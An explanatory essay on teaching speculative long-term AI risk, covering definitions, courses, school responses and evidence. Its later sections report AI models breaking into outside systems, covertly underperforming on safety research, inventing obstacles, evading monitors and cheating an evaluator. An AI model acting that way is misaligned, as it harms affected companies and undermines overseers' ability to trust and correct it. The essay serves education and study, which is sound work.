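# Teaching speculative long-term AI risks with attention to evidence and uncertainty

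## What is taught, where, and why it is difficult

Education about long-term AI risk covers harms that advanced AI systems might cause in the coming years or decades. Schools, universities and volunteer-run courses now teach the subject, usually alongside harms that AI already causes, such as fraud and biased decisions. The main long-term concern is that people might build AI systems that can act on their own for long periods, and then be unable to correct or stop them. The subject is difficult to teach because the most severe harms have never occurred, which leaves teachers without past cases to use, and because specialists disagree sharply about how likely such a loss of control is. Some think human extinction is the most likely outcome, while others regard the argument for the risk as untestable.

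### Highly autonomous systems and loss of control

A highly autonomous AI system carries out long tasks and makes choices along the way with little human supervision. A simple chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while a more autonomous system, usually called an AI agent, receives a goal and works through the steps itself. Klein (2026), in *Headlines Warn of an AI Apocalypse. How Should Schools Respond?*, gives booking travel and fixing software as examples. Autonomy comes in degrees, which a class can see by asking how many decisions a familiar product makes between human checks.

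Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Official definitions are similar, but they differ on whether to include the difficulty of regaining control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes it, describing advanced systems that operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but does not mention regaining that ability.

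Suppose an agent breaks into another company's computers during a test, and its operators notice and switch it off. Under the Singapore wording, nobody has lost control in the full sense, but a student could argue that under the European wording somebody did temporarily. A class that has not settled on one definition can spend an hour debating whether loss of control has "already happened" when the students disagree only about what the term means.

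The Singapore document includes two ways people could lose control of AI. They may cede it passively, for instance by handing over one decision after another for convenience until nobody can take them back. Or AI systems may actively undermine the measures meant to restrain them so that they can pursue their own goals. The active route involves misalignment, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. Students who have grown up with film robots often need to hear early that misalignment does not require malice or feelings.

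Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. It is distinct from loss of control, which might lead to such an outcome or to serious harm that people survive and repair.

### Why the worst outcomes count as speculative

A speculative risk is a possible harm that has not occurred and whose probability cannot be estimated from past cases. Insurers can estimate the probability of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, but there is no such record for a permanent loss of control over AI. Calling a risk speculative does not mean that the concern is foolish or that the harm is unlikely.

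There is some evidence for parts of the loss-of-control scenario. The Singapore document describes AI systems that use limited control-undermining capabilities in certain situations. It classes this as evidence about component capabilities, which does not establish that current systems could cause a full loss of control. Getting from those capabilities to a full loss of control takes a further argument, which students can examine.

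These risks are also called speculative because accounts of them lack detail. In September 2026 Scripps News carried a CNN report on the question of exactly how software would kill 8.3 billion people. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation known for its warnings about advanced AI, thinks extinction is the most likely outcome. He considers the method beside the point, because a system that had improved itself without human help would find strategies that people cannot imagine. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, replied that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, pointed out that making a virus requires many steps to go right in the right order, and called the appeal to an unfathomable intelligence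 "handwaving".

Soares has a point, since people could hardly list in advance the methods of something much cleverer than they are. But an ending without details gives students nothing to check beyond its premises, such as whether AI systems will improve themselves and whether their goals would conflict with human survival. Most of the useful teaching time should probably go to those premises.

### University courses

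The nearest thing to a survey of the field comes from Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Prompting*. They read public syllabi and course pages from Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and several other providers. Across the university courses they found the same three components:

- grounding in how machine learning and generative models work;
- safety concepts, including robustness (whether a system holds up under unusual or hostile inputs), interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend);
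- evaluation work, in which students design tests, analyse failures and propose remedies.

Courses differ in emphasis. Stanford's leans towards interpretability and adversarial analysis, while Carnegie Mellon's covers privacy, data poisoning and ways of getting a model to break its safety rules. The Japanese courses in the scan put more weight on ethics and social justice and spend less time on technical testing.

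Tan and colleagues call their scan of courses illustrative rather than exhaustive, and it is inconsistent about Princeton's seminar. They write that the seminar includes coding projects that replicate safety papers, but rate its technical practice as limited in their comparison table. The scan compares courses by how much technical practice they offer and barely covers how they teach a harm that nobody has observed, which is a bigger gap for anyone planning a class on long-term risk. Tan and colleagues also built a seven-week course that aims to teach students to recognise common failures, plan simple evaluations and propose mitigations, and students rated it well in a small survey. This approach suits false answers and leaked data, where there are failures to study, but is harder to apply to loss of control.

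Individual syllabi show how far courses differ. The autumn schedule that Stanford (2024) published for its introductory course, CS120, starts with current technical methods and lists some discussion of future risks. Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2026) has sessions on AI trajectories and on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that improve AI systems. Its preparatory readings for applicants include an essay titled as a look back from 2030 at how things went wrong. At the University of Pennsylvania, Roth's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment* lists the "off-switch game", a mathematical model from research on human oversight of machines, and theorems about combining conflicting preferences. Students from all three courses could truthfully say they had studied AI safety, though they would have learned rather little in common.

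Courses for non-specialists differ in when they cover catastrophic AI risks. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (Biswas, Fussell and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-credit course that the University of Texas at Austin opened to its whole community in autumn 2023. Of the 788 people who signed up, only 132 were undergraduates taking it for credit. The thirteenth of its fourteen lectures covered "AI Alignment and Existential Threats", after five on foundations and others on disinformation, bias and work.

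Open Casebook's *A template syllabus*, written for law schools, reverses the order. It starts with the potentially catastrophic consequences of unregulated AI, then covers particular risks, then the legal tools. The template states that when, how and why such risks will emerge is unknown. Even so, students who start with catastrophe may read everything afterwards as a step towards it. The Texas students were better prepared to question the topic when they reached it, but they had only a single one-hour session to do so.

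### Reading groups and fellowships

Students and nonprofits run much of the teaching. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group that meets in small sections led by experienced teaching assistants, with no work between meetings. Its outline covers forecasts of AI progress, how training can produce misaligned systems, threat models, oversight methods, government policy and, finally, careers in the field. At the University of Virginia, the Virginia AI Security Initiative took applications for introductory fellowships in AI safety and AI policy in autumn 2026. BlueDot Impact, one of the providers in the scan by Tan and colleagues, runs mentored cohorts in alignment and governance. *AISN #83*, a newsletter issue from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, presents a free introductory course on Coursera.

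These groups give long-term risk far more time than a general university course can, and their participants chose to attend. The organisers also tend to hold a view on the subject. The Virginia group describes managing the risks of advanced AI on its website as one of the most important issues of our time, and the MIT outline has no session devoted to critics of the argument. This doesn't make the teaching bad, but a facilitator who wants the opposing case discussed will probably have to introduce it.

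### Schools, and the warnings of September 2026

Schools have the youngest students and the least time. They have mostly worried about AI problems that were already happening, such as threats to student data and pupils making deepfakes. In September 2026, the question of whether AI could cause human extinction reached schools within weeks.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic early that month. In a public thread, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The thread drew tens of millions of views, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon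 was right and personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within the next decade. By 9 September, Tom's Hardware had put the figure in a headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* covers the next few days. Leaders of rival laboratories agreed that development should slow. China dismissed the American executives' concerns as fearmongering, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

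Two lesson packs followed, both on the same marketplace. P4C Newsroom's *Anthropic researcher believes more than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* is for computing, religious studies and PSHE (personal, social, health and economic education, a subject in English schools). Tes' *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei calls for AI development to slow down* offers a 60-minute lesson for ages 13 to 16 and a shorter version for registration time with ages 11 to 13. *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI* (Bernard and McNall, 2026), a newspaper column published that month, urged schools and parents to talk with children about AI. On 3 October more than 60 well-known online creators, including Mark Rober and the makers of the Kurzgesagt videos, launched a campaign to slow AI down. Many pupils will now have heard the claim before any teacher raises it.

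Hubinger and Coxon both said that current models are not an extinction threat. They fear later systems that improve faster than people can supervise them. The public description of the P4C pack gives the 10% figure without that remark. A 12-year-old who hears only the number could reasonably conclude that the chatbot on the family computer is the danger.

### Scenario, forecast and precaution

A scenario describes one way events could unfold and does not by itself indicate how likely that is. A forecast gives the probability that something will happen by a stated date, so that it can be scored. Precaution means acting to reduce a possible serious harm before its likelihood is established.

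The September statements make good practice material because they differ in how close they come to being forecasts. Coxon's phrase gives a date but no probability. The word "could" makes it a claim about what is possible, though the date makes it sound like a forecast. Hubinger's estimate gives both a period and a probability, so it is much closer to a forecast, though it is still one person's judgement. In CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he thinks a bad outcome is very unlikely if developers build AI in the right way and very likely if they build it in the wrong way. An overall forecast would also need a probability that they will build it in the right way.

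### Two errors

Confusion between these terms produces two common mistakes, and they pull in opposite directions.

One mistake is to present a scenario as a forecast. For example, a teacher might tell a class, "By 2035 AI systems will run the power grid, and they will refuse to let anyone switch them off." This presents one imagined sequence of events as the future, without giving students a probability to question or mentioning that specialists disagree. The teacher could instead say, "In one scenario, companies hand the running of power grids to AI systems, which later resist being switched off. This has not happened, experts disagree about how likely anything like it is, and we cannot judge that from the story alone." Students can still discuss what would have to go wrong at each step.

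The second error is rejecting precaution because the scenario is uncertain. The imagined teacher says, "Nobody can show that AI will ever escape our control, so there is no reason to do anything about it now." The first half is true, but the second does not follow, because a precaution is by definition something people do before they know how likely the harm is. The teacher could say instead, "Nobody knows how likely this is, so for each proposed precaution we should ask what its drawbacks are, how much it might help, and whether we could reverse it if the worry proved mistaken."

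The corrected sentence does not commit the class to any particular measure. In late September 2026, six American AI companies signed a voluntary accord to monitor their models during training and use and to have outsiders assess their safety practices. Coxon has suggested a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. Both are precautions against harms of unknown probability, but they differ enormously in cost, so a student can consistently support the first and oppose the second. A student could also agree with Xing that lawmakers need a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences before they legislate, but would still have to consider what might happen while they wait.

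*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts, says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Teaching a scenario as a forecast lets students ignore the risk of acting too early, and dismissing precaution outright lets them ignore the risk of waiting.

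## Deciding whether to teach the subject and for what purpose

A teacher who can teach the subject well still has to decide whether to spend lesson time on it. Most schools have few hours for AI of any kind, and a lesson on a possible loss of control over AI leaves less time for other topics.

### Whether present harms should take the time

In September 2026, Justin Reich, who directs MIT's Teaching Systems Lab, a research group on teacher learning, argued against teaching the subject. He told Klein that teachers and families have plenty to discuss in the harms AI systems cause today and need not speculate about future ones. He also distrusts the technology executives who issue the warnings: "They're self-motivated, and they're really bad at predicting the future." Some critics suspect that these executives want regulation to keep out competitors, or want to advertise how powerful their products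 are.

The argument about motives is a good reason not to take an executive's prediction on trust, but some warnings come from people with no product to sell, such as Soares, and a class can examine motives as part of the lesson. The argument about time is harder to answer, because a pupil may well see a deepfake this year and a teacher can show that pupil how to check it.

Two school leaders in the same article take a different view, though neither was responding directly to Reich. Matthew Callison, who directs innovation for the South Fayette Township schools near Pittsburgh, drew a mostly practical lesson from the headlines, that schools should vet AI tools more carefully. He also wants students to have "constructive conversations" with caring adults about what the technology could mean, good and bad. Heidi Sipe, superintendent of the Umatilla School District in Oregon, said the potential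 dangers will remain part of discussions suited to pupils' development. She wants students to read, question, and ask what role AI should play in their lives when some things are "beyond all of our control right now".

Neither of them proposed a unit on human extinction, so they are closer to Reich than they first appear. A school could largely satisfy all three by spending its planned hours on present harms and preparing a short, honest answer for pupils who ask about extinction, as many now will given what has happened since September. The case for a full unit is stronger for older students taking an elective with enough hours for it.

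The subject also includes questions that districts face now, such as whether a school should let an AI agent act on its accounts. Rebecca Winthrop, who led a study of generative AI in schools at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told Klein that districts should be very careful with agents because nobody has tested them for school use. A lesson on whether to allow agents covers autonomy and human oversight without speculation, so it is probably the best starting point for a teacher who is short of time.

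### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

A related worry is that talk of extinction makes people care less about harms that are already happening. *Nature*'s editors raised this worry in a 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public discusses extreme risks. They called narratives about existential risk fearmongering and wanted discussion of actual risks instead.

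In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risks makes people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, three groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

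Participants in the first study then rated how capable AI was of causing each possible outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. They used all three ratings in the third study. The table gives the main effects of reading the existential-risk headlines, in points on the rating scale.

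| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

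"Not significant" here means not significant after correcting for the many tests involved, as the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study suggests distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. In the third study, every group also rated existential harms as clearly less likely than immediate ones.

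Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, goes further, treating the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

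The experiments are a poor guide to the effects of a term of teaching. Participants came from an online survey panel and needed only a few minutes to read five headlines, whereas students would hear about the subject for weeks from someone who may also grade them. The ratings also measured concern rather than learning. A student could stay just as worried about deepfakes but learn less about how to spot one because the class spent that hour on something else. Although people can worry about two things at once, teaching hours are fixed, so the study does not answer Reich's objection about time.

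*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, raises a similar point about institutions. It accepts the study as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. A head teacher dividing up a training budget faces something closer to the institutional question. To settle it for schools, researchers would have to compare classes that spent the same total hours on AI, with some spending several of those hours on long-term risk, and test at the end of term what pupils could do about present harms.

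### What the OECD and European Union framework asks of pupils

Official guidance for teachers includes little on long-term AI risk. In June 2026 the European Union and the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the PISA school tests, released the final version of *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. None of its 19 competences mentions loss of control or extinction.

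In the closest activity, pupils watch short videos of self-driving cars in different situations, compare what the cars do with what a human driver might do, and discuss when human judgement should override the algorithm. At a more advanced level, pupils set checkpoints for reviewing the AI's part in a group project. Another competence covers AI use whose effects differ from the user's immediate goals. This is close to misalignment, but the example is a tool that picks advertisements based on someone's browsing history.

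*Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), the German edition of the OECD and European Union's framework, also lists things that pupils should know. These include that AI systems work with varying degrees of autonomy and that people should understand, check and regulate them. The glossary defines AI agents and artificial general intelligence, but no competence uses either term. It describes artificial general intelligence as systems that match or exceed the versatility and competence of a well-educated adult, and adds that none exist at present. Pupils should be curious about how AI might develop, but they could meet every expectation in the framework without learning that experts disagree about whether people will stay in control of AI.

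Teachers can still cover the subject, because the framework is not binding and encourages them to choose their own emphasis. It also predates the September warnings. But it contributes to the 2029 round of PISA, which will test media and AI literacy for the first time, so schools that plan around the framework will probably leave long-term risk out. A teacher who wants official support for a single lesson could extend the self-driving car activity. The class might start with a car whose driver can take the wheel, move on to a system whose operator checks it once a day, and then work out what the operator would need in order to notice a problem and stop it.

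The framework's aim of teaching pupils to question phrases such as "AI thinks" and "AI understands" needs some care in such a lesson, because warnings about loss of control often describe systems that want, resist and deceive. The anthropomorphism review suggests that human-like descriptions may make speculative AI agents seem more vivid, but says the effect needs more research. Teachers can avoid most of the difficulty by describing the behaviour. Pupils can investigate the statement "The program kept running after the operator told it to stop" more easily than "the AI refused to die", which mostly presents the program as a character.

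### Understanding, raising concern and recruiting

A teacher who decides to cover the subject needs to know what the teaching is for. Some courses aim to help students understand the dispute. Others aim to make people more concerned, or to bring them into AI safety work. A course can have more than one of these aims, but the main purpose affects what students read and how the course ends.

| Purpose | Reading list | Last session |
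|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The argument for the risk beside its critics, for instance Soares beside Khlaaf and Xing | Students explain the view they reject in terms its supporters would accept, and say what evidence would change their minds |
| Raising concern | Whatever moves the audience most | Something to do, such as signing a petition or writing to a legislator |
| Recruiting | A short case for the risk, then current research problems and methods | Careers, research projects and introductions to organisations |

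If the purpose is understanding, the course can succeed whatever students conclude about the risks. A student who finishes it less worried may have learned as much as any other.

Raising concern is a poor purpose for a class, partly because it is easy to do without educating anyone. In the Zurich experiments, five headlines moved ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Aiming to raise concern can also distort the choice of material. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would mobilise the public and tested some on 1,063 people. They report that concern rises when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health. Messages about extinction do worse, in their view, because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge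 exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. A teacher who followed this advice would drop extinction from the reading list because it persuades fewer people, regardless of whether the argument is sound. Trying to raise concern could also simply frighten younger pupils.

The reading group run by MIT AI Alignment is an example of a course that leads towards safety work. The last session in its spring 2026 outline covers how empirical research works, which research agendas are active and what careers exist. No session is devoted to the critics. An organiser who cared more about understanding could keep nearly all the technical material, give the last session to the critics and offer the careers talk as an optional extra meeting.

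Recruitment can be a legitimate aim. Engineering societies recruit, and adults who apply to a group with "AI alignment" in its name can expect to hear about jobs. But pupils in a compulsory lesson did not choose to attend, and students on a credit course depend on the teacher for a grade. Teachers owe both a course that can succeed even if students disagree with its conclusions. A volunteer group has more freedom, provided it states its purpose on the sign-up page.

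### Criticism of university groups

The best-known criticism of this campus activity is probably a 2023 *Washington Post* article, "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse". *Big bang, low bar* quotes its main charges. The article called the risk purely hypothetical and cited critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". Critics also complained that believers obsess over one kind of catastrophe and neglect many others.

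*Big bang, low bar* defends taking the risk seriously against such dismissals. That answers only part of the criticism, because someone could take the risk seriously and still dislike a course that steers students into jobs. An organiser would presumably reply that the risks matter as much as the Virginia group's website says they do and that, if so, helping willing adults find work on the problem benefits them and everyone else. This is a reasonable defence of recruiting, but it does not answer the complaint that the course is too narrow. Organisers could address that complaint fairly easily by inviting a critic to one session and spending part of another comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

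The word "fixated" may fit some student groups better than it fits their universities. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, in which 70% agreed with the same statement. The comparison is rough because the surveys covered different populations in different years, and both took place long before the warnings of September 2026. Still, it does not suggest that the campus as a whole was fixated on AI catastrophe. People who sign up for a safety reading group are probably more convinced of the risk than their classmates.

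## Sorting the claims by the evidence behind them

Whatever a course is for, its students need to know how much of the argument for catastrophic loss of control people have actually seen happen. The answer varies so much between parts of the argument that it helps to split it into five claims:

1. AI systems will do long tasks without supervision.
2. They will sometimes pursue goals that nobody intended.
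3. They may hide this.
4. Safeguards will fail to catch it.
5. The damage will be global and irreversible.

Strong evidence for one claim does not make up for weak evidence for another. (Multiplying probabilities along such a chain has problems of its own, which belong with the teaching of scenarios.)

Four kinds of evidence bear on these claims, listed here roughly from strongest to weakest. The first is behaviour that people noticed while using or testing a system, without having arranged for it. The second is constructed experiments, in which researchers arrange conditions to find out whether a system can show a behaviour. Such an experiment can establish that the behaviour is possible, but not how common it is elsewhere. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, for example, it warned that many findings would not carry over to ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and safety filters.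 The third is extrapolation, which assumes that a measured trend will continue. The fourth is argument from theory, which reasons from premises to a result that nobody has measured. The ranking is only rough because a careful experiment can be better evidence than a badly recorded incident.

### Long tasks without supervision

AI companies already give agents work that lasts many hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks.

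The best-known measure of the trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating success to task length to find where success crosses 50%. A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about 27 hours. The model may finish them much sooner, but students often think it works alone for that long.

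Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's older estimate was a doubling every 7 months, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. A class can extrapolate from both rates. If d is the doubling time in months, the horizon after t months is 27 × 2^(t/d) hours.

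| Doubling time | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 272 hours | about 2,743 hours |
| 7 months | about 89 hours | about 291 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 272 hours is nearly seven weeks of work and 89 hours is just over two. The choice of doubling time changes the one-year answer threefold and the two-year answer more than ninefold. Neither row is a forecast, because neither includes a probability that the trend will hold. Doubts about a trend can also be wrong. *METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026, expected progress to slow that year or the next, but a 3.6-month doubling time still amounts to the tenfold yearly growth the post described.

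The measure leaves out several things that matter for loss of control. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar and that horizons are much shorter on METR's chart for 80% success. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real work. A program can score the tasks, they involve no other agents, and few of them limit resources or punish mistakes. An agent running a company's accounts would face all the difficulties that are missing or rare in these tasks.

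Work that calls for judgement is also harder to measure. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam found in data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI that models handled much shorter tasks than the benchmark trend implies. Naam's comparison is probably the most important of these objections for this claim, because it concerns work that people actually give to AI.

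The time horizon estimates also have statistical problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. An estimate of 27 hours could then become anything from about 12 to 62.

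Even a perfect measure of task length would cover only part of the claim. Whether AI systems work unsupervised also depends on what people allow. For example, OpenAI paused access to its long-running model when problems appeared.

### Unintended goals

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that suit a lesson on distinguishing an event from how people interpret it and what they infer from it.

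Anyone with the logs could check the event itself. Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests in which they were told to break into fictional targets. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that was installed on 15 outside machines, and then got into a company's live database. These incidents count as observed even though they happened during tests, because nobody had arranged for the models to reach real targets. The conditions were still unusual, since the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards of the released products.

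In July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. By September it had withdrawn that interpretation, and it now attributes the behaviour to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

Two experiments help to explain the change. In the first, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident, and the copies labelled 79% of them as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly reached that conclusion for only about 1% of its actions. In the second, the researchers re-ran the model from just before it committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the target was real. The share of runs whose reasoning mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11%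 to 88%, but the share that went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time. Anthropic acknowledges that simulated replies cannot fully reproduce the original conditions and that AI models did much of the grading.

A student could reasonably ask whether any of these incidents shows an unintended goal. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of them. They still count as misalignment, because nobody intended an attack on real companies, but they do not show an unintended goal if "goal" means a purpose of the system's own. It helps if the class agrees on a meaning before arguing about the evidence.

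Any claim about future systems is an inference. The incidents do not show that a more capable model will escape permanently. They also do not show that a configuration mistake explains everything, since one of the four models correctly identified its target as a real company and attacked it, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

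Comparisons between models need similar care. Anthropic cautioned in July that the incidents "were not part of a controlled, experimental comparison", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. The UK institute has run tests that allow a controlled comparison, in simulated settings with no real targets. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate fell substantially when the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope.

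Other results point the opposite way, so a class should not conclude that each new model is simply worse than the last. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many serious warning signs with Astra as with its predecessor. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer Claude models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

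### Concealment

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did less work on some safety research without telling the people who had asked for it. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's account at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Staff had noticed the model adding unnecessary steps, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist.

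To test this, researchers made pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the other. That is a gap of about 6 percentage points, or roughly 40% fewer items, and students should see both figures because the second sounds much larger. They should also notice that Astra left most of the checklist undone in both versions. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

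The researchers then removed some of the runs to see what might explain the gap. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, gives the results:

| Runs removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also those whose reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also those whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

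Ethical doubt is therefore correlated with the lower performance, but it may not be the cause, because runs with doubt could differ from the rest in other ways. The performance gap grew from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful results. Reversing the effect of one set of training data made the gap disappear, but OpenAI could not tell from this what had caused it.

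OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation for the behaviour, and it found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety research. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon suggested that the model is "uncomfortable" training other models to misbehave. Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would simply tell the user it did not want to help. Roon also called the behaviour misaligned, so the two disagree less than it seems. A student who concludes from these results that "AI is sabotaging safety research to protect itself" is adding a motive that OpenAI did not find in the experiment.

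Concealment has also turned up outside experiments. In 0.25% of employees' ordinary requests about safety and 0.11% of those about capabilities, Astra's reasoning showed that it had decided to withhold help without saying so. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, describes a more serious case. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, all without a human directing the individual steps.

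Anthropic, by contrast, found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents. A teacher who combines the two companies' cases into one story about AI "breaking out and covering its tracks" would describe Anthropic's incidents inaccurately.

### Failed safeguards

Some safeguards failed in 2026 and others worked, so students need to ask which safeguard a claim is about. OpenAI's monitors did not flag Astra's underperformance as misalignment. The company's tests before internal use had also missed some failures of the long-running model. OpenAI then built new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access.

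Anthropic checked whether its current monitors would have caught its incidents. The monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably. Another kind, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's statements that nothing was real. This result is a problem for the hope that people can supervise AI by reading its reasoning.

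Monitoring can detect a problem without immediately stopping it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September an OpenAI model that was supposed to be offline during training reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. The article also describes a safeguard that worked. OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it sometimes exceeded its permissions and misreported what it had done. Based on later testing, OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

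The case for expecting safeguards to get worse is based partly on evidence about monitoring. OpenAI found that Astra could evade monitoring of its reasoning, although most of the tests instructed it to do so, and it was less likely than its predecessor to violate restrictions overall. Models also recognise more often that they are being tested, and OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. According to Transformer, a news site about AI, the independent evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this awareness made Apollo's own tests of Astra less useful. A model that passes a test may therefore be safe, or it may only behave well when it detects a test.

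Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment". His remark is a reason not to assume that safeguards will keep up, which is a weaker claim than predicting that they will fail.

### Global and irreversible damage

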